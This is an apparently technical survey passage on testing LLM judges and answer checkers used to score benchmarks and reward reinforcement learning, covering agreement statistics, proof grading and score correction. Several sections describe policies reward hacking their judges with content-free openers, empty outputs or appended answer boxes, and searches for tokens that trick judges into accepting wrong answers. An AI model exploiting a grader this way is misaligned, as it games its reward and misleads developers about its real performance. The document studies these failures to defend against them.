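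The run with xVerify-3B, which returns a verdict without writing reasoning, did not have this problem. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest at the end. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this kind for training. Their evidence is one run, but it is consistent with their fixed tests, where xVerify accepted almost no nonsense answers.

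### Persistent errors that the policy did not exploit

A systematic error does not always lead to a plateau or collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming problems whose original tests, about three per problem, consistently accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5B model against these tests and another against about 105 tests per problem. The first copy received 8.4 points more reward during training. On new problems, it scored only 0.2 points lower than the second, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop.

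The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not detectably grow over 400 steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to seek out weak tests. This is likely because a wrong program that passes one problem's tests doesn't help on the next problem, whereas "Thought process:" can earn a reward on almost any question. Zhang's results cover only small models and short runs, and a stronger policy might find a more general exploit.

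This means an LLM judge that consistently misreads one unusual reference answer is much less dangerous than one that consistently accepts a particular opener. Yet in a validation sample, each error could appear as a single disagreement with the human label and lower kappa by the same amount.

### Error rates that change without exploitation

A judge's error rates can also change just because the policy improves. Huang and colleagues found that rules missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to compare. The rules' average recall was 92% on responses from the two strongest models tested and higher on responses from weaker ones.

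False positives may increase too, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In a study Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge with no reference answer rejected a smaller share of wrong responses as the models writing them became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. A reference answer should make wrong final answers easier to catch. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that judges with a reference answer show a similar decline, but this still needs to be tested during training.

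## Does agreement on final answers show that the reasoning was checked?

High agreement on final answers doesn't show that anyone checked the reasoning, because the judge and the annotators are often instructed to ignore it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the short-answer test, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was instructed not to grade the steps. It disagreed with human experts on only nine of 800 solutions, which gives a kappa of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the judge can match final answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge can tell if a correct answer was reached by sound reasoning or by luck.

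### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In the earlier question about the probability of exactly one head in two coin tosses, a model might write that heads followed by tails has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and that no other order gives exactly one head. The product is really 1/4, so the model has doubled it. It has also missed tails followed by heads, which halves the total. The two errors cancel, and the answer of 1/2 matches the reference. With three tosses, the same two errors would give 1/4 instead of 3/8.

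Suppose that 300 of 500 responses have the right final answer, and that 60 of those 300 have faulty reasoning. If the judge and the annotators both grade only the final answers and make no errors, their kappa is 1. If the annotators then relabel the sample and require valid reasoning as well, the judge's original verdicts have a kappa of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 23% (60 out of 260).

In a real example from Luong and colleagues, the problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, which requires a² = a + 20 and b = 0. The only positive solution is a = 5, so o3 declared g(x) = 5x the unique answer. The answer is correct, but o3 had only ruled out other functions of that form, and its solution would earn little or no credit in a competition.

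*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correct final answers come with flawed reasoning. Experts graded the reasoning in solutions that reached the correct answer to competition problems from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. A judge that checked only final answers would have rated the two models about equally, no matter how closely it agreed with human annotators.

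Benchmark designers can narrow this gap by making answers hard to guess. Luong and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions for this reason. In one problem, they ask for the smallest integer n for which an equation has infinitely many solutions, rather than whether such an n exists.

### Labelling the answer and the reasoning separately

In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) labeled each output's final answer and its reasoning separately. They were studying methods that save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about earlier text, and wanted to know whether answers that stayed correct still had valid support.

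Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the reasoning as correct, partially correct, wrong, absent or impossible to judge. The analysis counts every rating except "correct" as not fully correct. Reasoning fails if, for example, it starts from a wrong set-up, misapplies a theorem, makes an unsupported step or contradicts its own final answer. A person labelled 400 outputs by the same criteria, and a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded them too.

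| Task (100 outputs each) | κ, Claude and person | κ, Claude and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Clinical calculations (MedCalc-Bench) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Finding facts in long documents (RULER) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

A second person labelled 50 of the outputs, and their labels agreed with the first person's at a kappa of 0.92. These values are about as high as those for final answers, so a judge told to check the reasoning can come close to a careful reader's judgments. But some of the 400 outputs have wrong final answers, and their reasoning is rarely fully correct, so the final answer alone predicts many of the reasoning labels. Calculating kappa only on outputs with correct final answers would be a stricter test and would probably give a lower value.

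Most disagreements were borderline cases, such as a sensible set-up with a key step missing, or a shortcut without justification. In one clinical example, the model was estimating a patient's kidney function. It calculated a body mass index of 18.13, stated that this was within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, and reached the correct final value. Claude accepted the reasoning, while the human annotator rejected it because 18.13 is below 18.5. (With the height and weight shown, the index is about 18.07.) The false statement didn't affect the result, so the two labels partly reflect different views of how much a harmless error should count.

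Ai and colleagues also measured how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with its full memory, the judge found faulty reasoning in 4.3% of correct answers on AIME and 42.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where a model can guess among the options. With one of the memory-saving methods, the AIME figure rose to 65.5%. Claude and the person disagreed on about 5% of the audited outputs, so judging error could account for most of the 4.3%, but not most of the 42.3% or 65.5%.

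People also agree more about results than about reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, several experts independently graded answers to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 56.2% of the time on a 0 to 3 grade for overall progress (kappa 0.40).

Reasoning quality is even harder to score in law. Raina and colleagues had the three law students rate how comprehensively GPT-5.4 covered each required step, and found almost no correlation (0.08) between these ratings and whether the model predicted the court's decision. Three LLM judges agreed with each other more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid.

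The students' ratings are too noisy to establish that. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that scored every analysis perfectly would then correlate at only about √0.23 = 0.48 with the students' average. The noise would also greatly weaken any measured correlation between good reasoning and correct predictions.

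### Experts and LLM graders on written proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so a grader has to check the argument itself. In Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus, 13 experts, mostly former IMO contestants, marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions that experts graded from 0 to 7. *GTBench* (2026) tests models on graph theory, and *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares an LLM with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants.

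| Study | Human graders with each other | LLM grader with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 90.4% agreement | 89.3% (GPT-5) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | weighted κ 0.76 | weighted κ below 0.70 |
| *GTBench*, direct prompt | κ 0.57 | κ 0.48 and 0.50 |
| *GTBench*, step-by-step prompt | κ 0.52 | κ 0.64 and 0.55 |
| *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt* | 86.7% agreement | 67.3% and 62.7% |

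Dekoninck and colleagues had about 10% of their proofs graded twice, and the two grades agreed 90.4% of the time. If the graders' mistakes are independent, each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. By similar reasoning, GPT-5 was wrong on about 6% of its 292 test proofs, so it was roughly as accurate as one expert. Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is less than the 64% a program would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

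The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful. Most disagreements between the experts arose because one of them had overlooked an error in the proof. If an error is subtle enough for one expert to miss, a second expert or a judge is more likely to miss it too, and their shared mistake counts as agreement. The true error rates could therefore be higher than 5% and 6%.

Ospanov and colleagues used a harder grading scale and a version of kappa that takes the size of a disagreement into account:

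κ_w = 1 − Σ w O / Σ w E, with w = (i − j)²

Here O is the observed share of proofs that receive grades i and j from the two graders, and E is the share expected by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts gave identical grades to only 58% of the solutions, but their weighted kappa was still 0.76 because they were within one point of each other on 85%. Exact agreement was lower in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), where two expert graders gave the same grade to 32.3% of 65 answers.

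In Ospanov and colleagues' main comparison, the best LLM graders reached a weighted kappa of 0.66 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. This was 0.10 below the experts, a gap that could be due to chance with only 48 solutions, but several well-known models were much further behind. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 reached 0.28, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. On average, Gemini 3 Pro was 1.4 points too generous and Kimi K2.5 was 2.2 points too generous, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.6 points too strict. The planted errors may explain part of the difficulty, since most of each solution still reads like the correct proof it came from.

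### Which way proof graders err

Weaker graders mostly fail by accepting flawed reasoning. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three leading models to recent olympiad-level problems. They marked 58% of the steps correct. A correct step had to be true, properly justified and free of any dependence on an earlier mistake.

The paper gives the average and harmonic mean of each grader's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, from which the two accuracies can be calculated. GPT-5 accepted about 94% of the correct steps and caught about 79% of the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 97% and caught only 15%, and it found no fault in about two thirds of the flawed solutions. The same model had a kappa of 0.88 with people when Zhao and colleagues asked it to compare final answers.

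The LLM in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt* erred in the opposite direction. When the teaching assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed a mistake, whereas the LLM's disagreements with them often involved a real mistake that it treated as more serious than they did. The LLM also required more explicit arguments and sometimes marked a student down for using a different method from the instructor's solution. On one of the later subproblems, the assistants agreed with each other on 93.3% of submissions and with the LLM on only 33.3%.

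Some of this strictness comes from unclear grading rules. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, explicitly requires its human experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it differs from the reference. Developers can also change the balance of errors by combining several verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepting a proof only when all verdicts are positive improves precision, while a majority vote improves recall. For a training reward, the unanimous rule is usually safer.

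### How total scores can agree when single grades don't

IMO-Bench includes a second LLM grader for full proofs. It receives the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and awards 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. Luong and colleagues compared its grades with experts' grades on 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 models. They averaged each model's grades over the 30 problems in each set. The grader's averages correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier set and 0.93 on the harder one.

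Another part of IMO-Bench tests grading one proof at a time. It contains 1,000 expert-graded solutions, split about equally between correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the right category for 54% of them. Guessing would give 25%, so o3's kappa is about 0.39.

Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast. The graders in the second test had no reference solution or guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on single proofs. Averaging alone can have a large effect. Suppose a grader is wrong on 40% of proofs, by three points each time, and errs upwards as often as downwards. The standard deviation of its error on one proof is √(0.4 × 3²) = 1.9 points. For an average of 30 proofs with independent errors, it falls to 1.9 / √30 = 0.35 points, or 5% of the maximum score. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the easier problems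 ranged from 12% to 89%, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. The expected correlation is then

24 / √(24² + 5²) = 0.98

This hypothetical grader badly misgrades two in five proofs, yet its correlation is higher than the real grader's. A constant bias wouldn't lower the correlation.

The correlation fell to 0.87 across 170 internal systems from Google's IMO project. Those systems may have been closer in ability, in which case grading errors would account for more of the differences in their scores.

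The automatic grader tends to score too high. In one proof, it failed to notice the invalid inference "A is at least B and A is at least C, so B is at least C". It can also be too harsh, as when it gave no credit to an unusual solution that left a condition out of a lemma. A human expert gave that solution 6 points out of 7 because the missing condition was easy to supply. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human graders when individual grades matter. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) similarly uses the automatic grader for most results and blind expert grading for one full run of each of two models.

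### Grading without a reference

The VerifyBench results showed that final answers are much harder to judge without a reference answer, but removing a reference proof can matter much less. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, and neither change was statistically significant. A judge can tell whether a final answer is right by comparing it with the reference answer, but a reference proof shows one valid argument without showing where a different one goes wrong.

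LLM judges may depend more on outside guidance when awarding partial credit. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, no model exceeded a weighted kappa of 0.53 without the reference solution and marking scheme. Some smaller models did better without these materials, apparently because the models couldn't follow the reference solution.

A judge without a reference has to rely on its own mathematics. Pandit and colleagues found that models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at catching errors. Stronger models are better at many things, so this doesn't prove that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were usually more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. Reasoning for longer also helped. For gpt-oss-120b, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 61% at low reasoning effort to 75% at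 high effort.

Judges also catch a smaller share of errors when a stronger model wrote the response, as in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote responses, were the easiest for all three judges to catch.

This can happen without any change in the judge. Suppose it catches a wrong answer exactly when it can solve the question itself, which it can do for 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. If half of a weak model's mistakes are on easy questions and half are on hard ones, the judge catches 60% of them. If a stronger model makes mistakes only on hard questions, the judge catches 30% of them. A validation sample of the weak model's responses would therefore make the judge look twice as good at catching the stronger model's mistakes as it is.

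Judges also have trouble with their own mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as both writers and judges, and three of them judged their own proofs less accurately than the other models' proofs. o3 was only 76.9% accurate on its own proofs.

### When the reference is wrong

If the reference answer is wrong, an annotator and a judge who both follow it will agree on a wrong verdict. Newer judges may be more prone to this because they follow instructions better. In Lee and colleagues' tests with wrong references, GPT-5 followed the reference far more closely than GPT-4o did, so it would have a higher kappa with annotators who trusted the same wrong references.

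Mistakes can enter when someone changes a question but not its answer. One IMO-Bench problem asks for every polynomial P with a leading coefficient of 1 that satisfies

P(x) + P(1/x) = [P(x + 1/x) + P(x − 1/x)] / 2

Luong and colleagues give the correct answer as a(x⁴ + 6) + bx². Every polynomial of that form satisfies the equation, but the problem also requires a leading coefficient of 1, which only x² and x⁴ + bx² + 6 have. The formula appears to be the answer to a version of the problem without that condition. It comes from the paper's discussion of common mistakes, and the benchmark's own answer key may be right. But an annotator or judge using this formula as the reference could reject a complete and correct answer.

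Measured error rates in reference answers and labels vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps. In a sample of questions that ask a model to write database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Researchers who collected model answers marked as wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels, found that 16.4% were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. These rates come from different tasks and older datasets, so they don't give an error rate for current mathematics or science benchmarks.

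Even a small error rate in the references matters more as models improve. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the judge follows every reference perfectly. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, about 7% of the answers the judge rejects are correct. If the model answers 95% correctly, that share rises to almost half. In both cases, the judge's kappa with annotators who follow the same references is 1.

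## How should a judge be tested before it is trusted?

Developers usually validate a judge on a few hundred genuine attempts by one model. To find out how it treats other kinds of response, they have to add those to the sample and report the error rates for each kind. Most of these added responses don't need annotators, because the developer constructs them and already knows the right verdict.

### Building the sample

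| Kind of response | Right verdict | Human labels needed? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempts by each model the judge will grade | Varies | Yes | Both error rates and kappa |
| The reference answer, rewritten in an equivalent form | YES | No | False negative rate |
| Solutions cut off before the answer | NO | No | False positive rate |
| Correct responses to a different question | NO | No | False positive rate |
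| Blanks, symbols and openers | NO | No | False positive rate for each string |

A program should discard any truncated or off-topic response that contains the reference answer. This can happen because solutions often state their answer well before the end, and two different questions can have the same answer, such as 12.

For genuine attempts, the developer should report the judge's results separately for each model that wrote the answers. Suppose a judge accepts 4 of 200 wrong answers by an old model and 5 of 25 wrong answers by a new one. The pooled false positive rate is 4%, but the rate for the new model is 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 39%. Strong models give few wrong answers, so a random sample of their answers rarely contains enough wrong ones. The developer can use harder questions, or have a different checker pick out probable failures for people to label. The judge under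 test shouldn't pick them, because if people label only the responses it rejected, the sample will contain none of its false positives.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the judge rejects all of n content-free replies. The highest acceptance rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. With no failures in 500 trials, the rate is probably below 0.6%.

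This bound applies only to the kind of reply tested. If the developer submits a colon as the answer to 500 mathematics questions, the result covers colons on similar questions, but not an opening brace, which fooled a judge that had rejected nearly everything else in Lyu and colleagues' tests. If the 500 trials are split among ten strings, with 50 questions each, the bound for any one string rises to about 6%.

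### Looking for replies that fool the judge

A fixed list of test strings will miss some that fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones close in meaning to three of their openers, then tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of the questions and "mental process" for 16.1%. Small changes in wording also mattered, as GPT-4o accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of the questions but "The solution" for only 7.6%.

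More aggressive searches find worse failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched judges' output distributions for tokens that trigger a YES. These tokens pushed false positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because a policy might never write such tokens. When the researchers appended more realistic tokens to responses, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based judges.

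Rule-based checkers need the same testing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong, partial and malformed answers and ran them through checkers before any training. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right value somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. In another test, a search program with access only to the rewards from a faulty mathematics checker found a wrong answer that earned a reward within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. Because Ray had planted the faults and supplied the candidate answers, this result measures how fast a search can find a weakness, not how common weaknesses are.

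The most realistic search is to train a policy briefly against the judge and then read what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi cite runs in which empty outputs took over within about 170 steps. In another study they cite, policies exploited six of eight planted judge biases after 68 to 478 steps. Huang and colleagues' two runs diverged after about 200 and 450 steps. A 500-step trial would therefore have exposed most of these problems, though a stronger policy or a longer run could still find others.

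### Two lists of what to report

Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026, includes a list of what RLVR studies should report. For the checker or judge, it covers:

- its identity, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage
- both error rates (or J, with its margin of error), measured on what the policy itself writes early and late in training
- whether the errors are random or systematic
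- the results of adversarial tests
- the rate of invalid responses

They also recommend reporting a trusted "oracle" reward beside the training reward, both the best and final checkpoints, and results from several random seeds.

It is most important to measure the error rates twice, because a judge's false positive rate can rise sharply as the policy's responses change. The rate of invalid responses is also a useful warning sign, and it takes less work to measure. At the end of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the judge still accepted about 90% of the outputs, although close to 100% were invalid if replies with no answer are counted as invalid.

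*Reliability without Validity* proposes a shorter protocol for judges that choose between two responses. Developers should report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside percent agreement, swap the order of the responses, and run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 without cached outputs. They should also test it on at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness. If the judge's test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

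| | Gupta and Joshi | *Reliability without Validity* |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Rewards in training | Comparing two responses |
| Main measure | Two error rates, or J | Kappa or alpha |
| Responses | The policy's own, early and late | Two or more fixed benchmarks |
| Attempts to fool the judge | Adversarial tests | Swapped order only |
| Repetition | Several training seeds | Three or more runs of the judge |

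The shorter protocol would not have prevented the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in that run, had a high kappa with human annotators and did well on a second test, VerifyBench. Position swaps don't apply to a judge that sees one response at a time, and none of the other steps involves a reply without an answer. Gupta and Joshi's list would have exposed the problem, but it doesn't say how many responses people should label or how to check those labels. The report should also include agreement between annotators.

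Running a judge several times on the same items is also a useful test. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each on whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Each judge's agreement with itself across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Turning off random sampling made the outputs repeatable but no more accurate. Verdicts should be steadier when the judge compares an answer with a short reference, and a developer can check this by repeating the runs, without any human labels.

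Neither list gives a minimum accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. These results might suggest a threshold, but the judge in the collapsed run would have met it.

### Correcting a benchmark score

When a judge is only scoring a benchmark, a developer who knows its error rates can correct the score. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, solving the earlier equation for a judge's observed score gives

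true accuracy = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges.

The legal judge from the section on kappa had a false positive rate of 3.2% and a false negative rate of 15%. If it gave another model a score of 70%, the corrected score would be

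(0.70 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.032) = 0.668 / 0.818 = 0.82

The raw score is 12 points too low because the judge rejects many correct answers and accepts few wrong ones. A judge would instead overstate the accuracy of a very weak model, one whose true accuracy is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is about 18% here.

The corrected score needs a wider interval than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. With x as the corrected score, y as the observed score and J = 1 − FNR − FPR, the squared standard error is approximately

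SE² = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the human-labelled sample. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 responses and its error rates came from 500 others, of which people marked 360 correct. The corrected score is then 82% ± 5 points. The usual interval around the raw score would be 70% ± 3 points, which is narrower but excludes 82%. Scoring more responses with the judge could not narrow the corrected interval below about ±4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. With only 100 human labels, the corrected interval would be ±9 points.

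In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example accepts 30% of wrong responses and 30% of the whole test set, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. If the same judge accepted 70% of the test set, their formula would require roughly 550 labels for an interval that narrow.

They also show that an uneven split between correct and incorrect responses can shorten the interval. They suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the early error rates to choose the split. For the legal judge and the 70% model, the formula gives about nine correct responses for every incorrect one, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false negative rate. That would be a poor sample for validating a training reward, where false positives matter more. Developers who want to use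 a judge for both purposes should label extra incorrect responses.

### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new model as on the labelled sample. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, but the second writes more detailed answers, which the legal judge tends to mark down. The judge's false negative rate is 15% for the first model and 25% for the second. The raw scores are 68.6% and 60.6%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 80% and 70.2%. The correction therefore widens a false gap of 8 points to almost 10.

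*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
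| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates across models exaggerated the wrong conclusion and made it look certain. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the models, and J was small here. Dividing by a J of 0.8 would magnify it much less.

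The last method in the table, PPI++, starts from human labels for the model being scored:

estimate = human accuracy on the labelled responses + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the labelled responses)

Suppose people mark 80% of a model's labelled responses correct, while the judge accepts 68% of the same responses and 70% of the unlabelled ones. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.68) = 81.4%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a nearly useless judge gets a λ near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds methods of this kind more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. However, they need human labels for every new model. Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval just missed the true value.

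Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the difference in J was within its margin of error, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

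Researchers often can't check this assumption on all their data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They resampled both the papers and the error rates to get an interval. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews, and the researchers acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that the same rates apply to such pairs.

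Correcting a score does not correct the individual verdicts behind it, so this method can't repair rewards. Related methods adjust the training update for known error rates, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points with real checkers and reward models. These methods assume that errors depend only on whether the response is correct, and nobody has tested them against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

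### Checking for an answer before calling the judge

The simplest defence against content-free replies is a program that rejects any response in which it finds no final answer. All ten of Zhao and colleagues' replies would fail this check, as would the empty outputs that made up 88% of the false positives in one study Gupta and Joshi cite.

Ray tested a deliberately faulty checker that accepted the first number in a response. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. These were synthetic answers to simple arithmetic problems, and Ray did not test the check with an LLM judge.

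A policy can learn to satisfy a weak version of the check. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to append the box that math-verify looks for. The program should also check the contents of the box, for example by requiring a number when the reference is a number. Passing only those contents to the judge would remove any opener written before the box. For long explanations, a program can't easily distinguish an answer from an opener, so the judge has to be robust to openers.

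The check will also reject correct answers that the model did not mark. Ray advises reporting the false positive rate alongside the share of responses accepted and the share the program could parse, because a checker can get a low false positive rate just by rejecting most formats.

Leaving the question out of the prompt, or using a judge trained to give only a verdict, can add further protection.

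### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues built their Master-RMs by adding examples of the failure to the training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually says what the problem asks for without answering it, and labelled it NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples, after checking that none of the ten test replies was among them.

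Multi-sub RM is a good comparison for the smaller judge because both use the same base model, prompt and original 160,000 examples. The extra 20,000 examples reduced the average false positive rate on the ten replies from 1.1% to 0.1%. Most of the improvement came on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On mathematics, Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or below.

There is little sign that adding so many NO labels made the judge too strict. Its kappa with people went from 0.91 to 0.90, a difference well within sampling error. On VerifyBench-Hard, the published scores imply that the judge rejected 28% of correct responses, down from 33%, and still accepted about 11% of incorrect ones.

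The evidence that this protection would last in training is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tried their newly found strings on GPT-4o but not on the Master-RMs. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs only offline.

Gupta and Joshi report that hardening a judge, by fine-tuning it on tokens that had fooled it, cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a fresh search still found tokens that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Hardening therefore seems worthwhile, but the developer has to repeat the search afterwards.

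### Reasoning first and taking a vote

Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five runs. With this method, judges often accepted more content-free replies in the earlier results on mathematics, but three of the four accepted fewer on general questions.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR, immediate verdict | With reasoning and vote | NaturalReasoning, immediate verdict | With reasoning and vote |
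|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 30.8% | 83.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 43.4% | 76.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 34.6% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 5.3% | 62.3% | 34.5% |

Even the improved rates are mostly too high for a training reward. Qwen2.5-72B on Multi-subject RLVR might be the one exception, but the same judge accepted nearly all the content-free replies on GSM8K when it reasoned first.

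The vote itself probably contributed little. Voting makes a judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether it is right or wrong. A majority of five runs accepts a bad reply less than 1% of the time if each run has a 10% chance of accepting it, but 99% of the time if each run has a 90% chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs improved balanced accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.5 points, which suggests that most of those judges' errors were also persistent.

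### Panels of judges

Using different models instead of repeated runs should help more, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors correlated and converted the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes:

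effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

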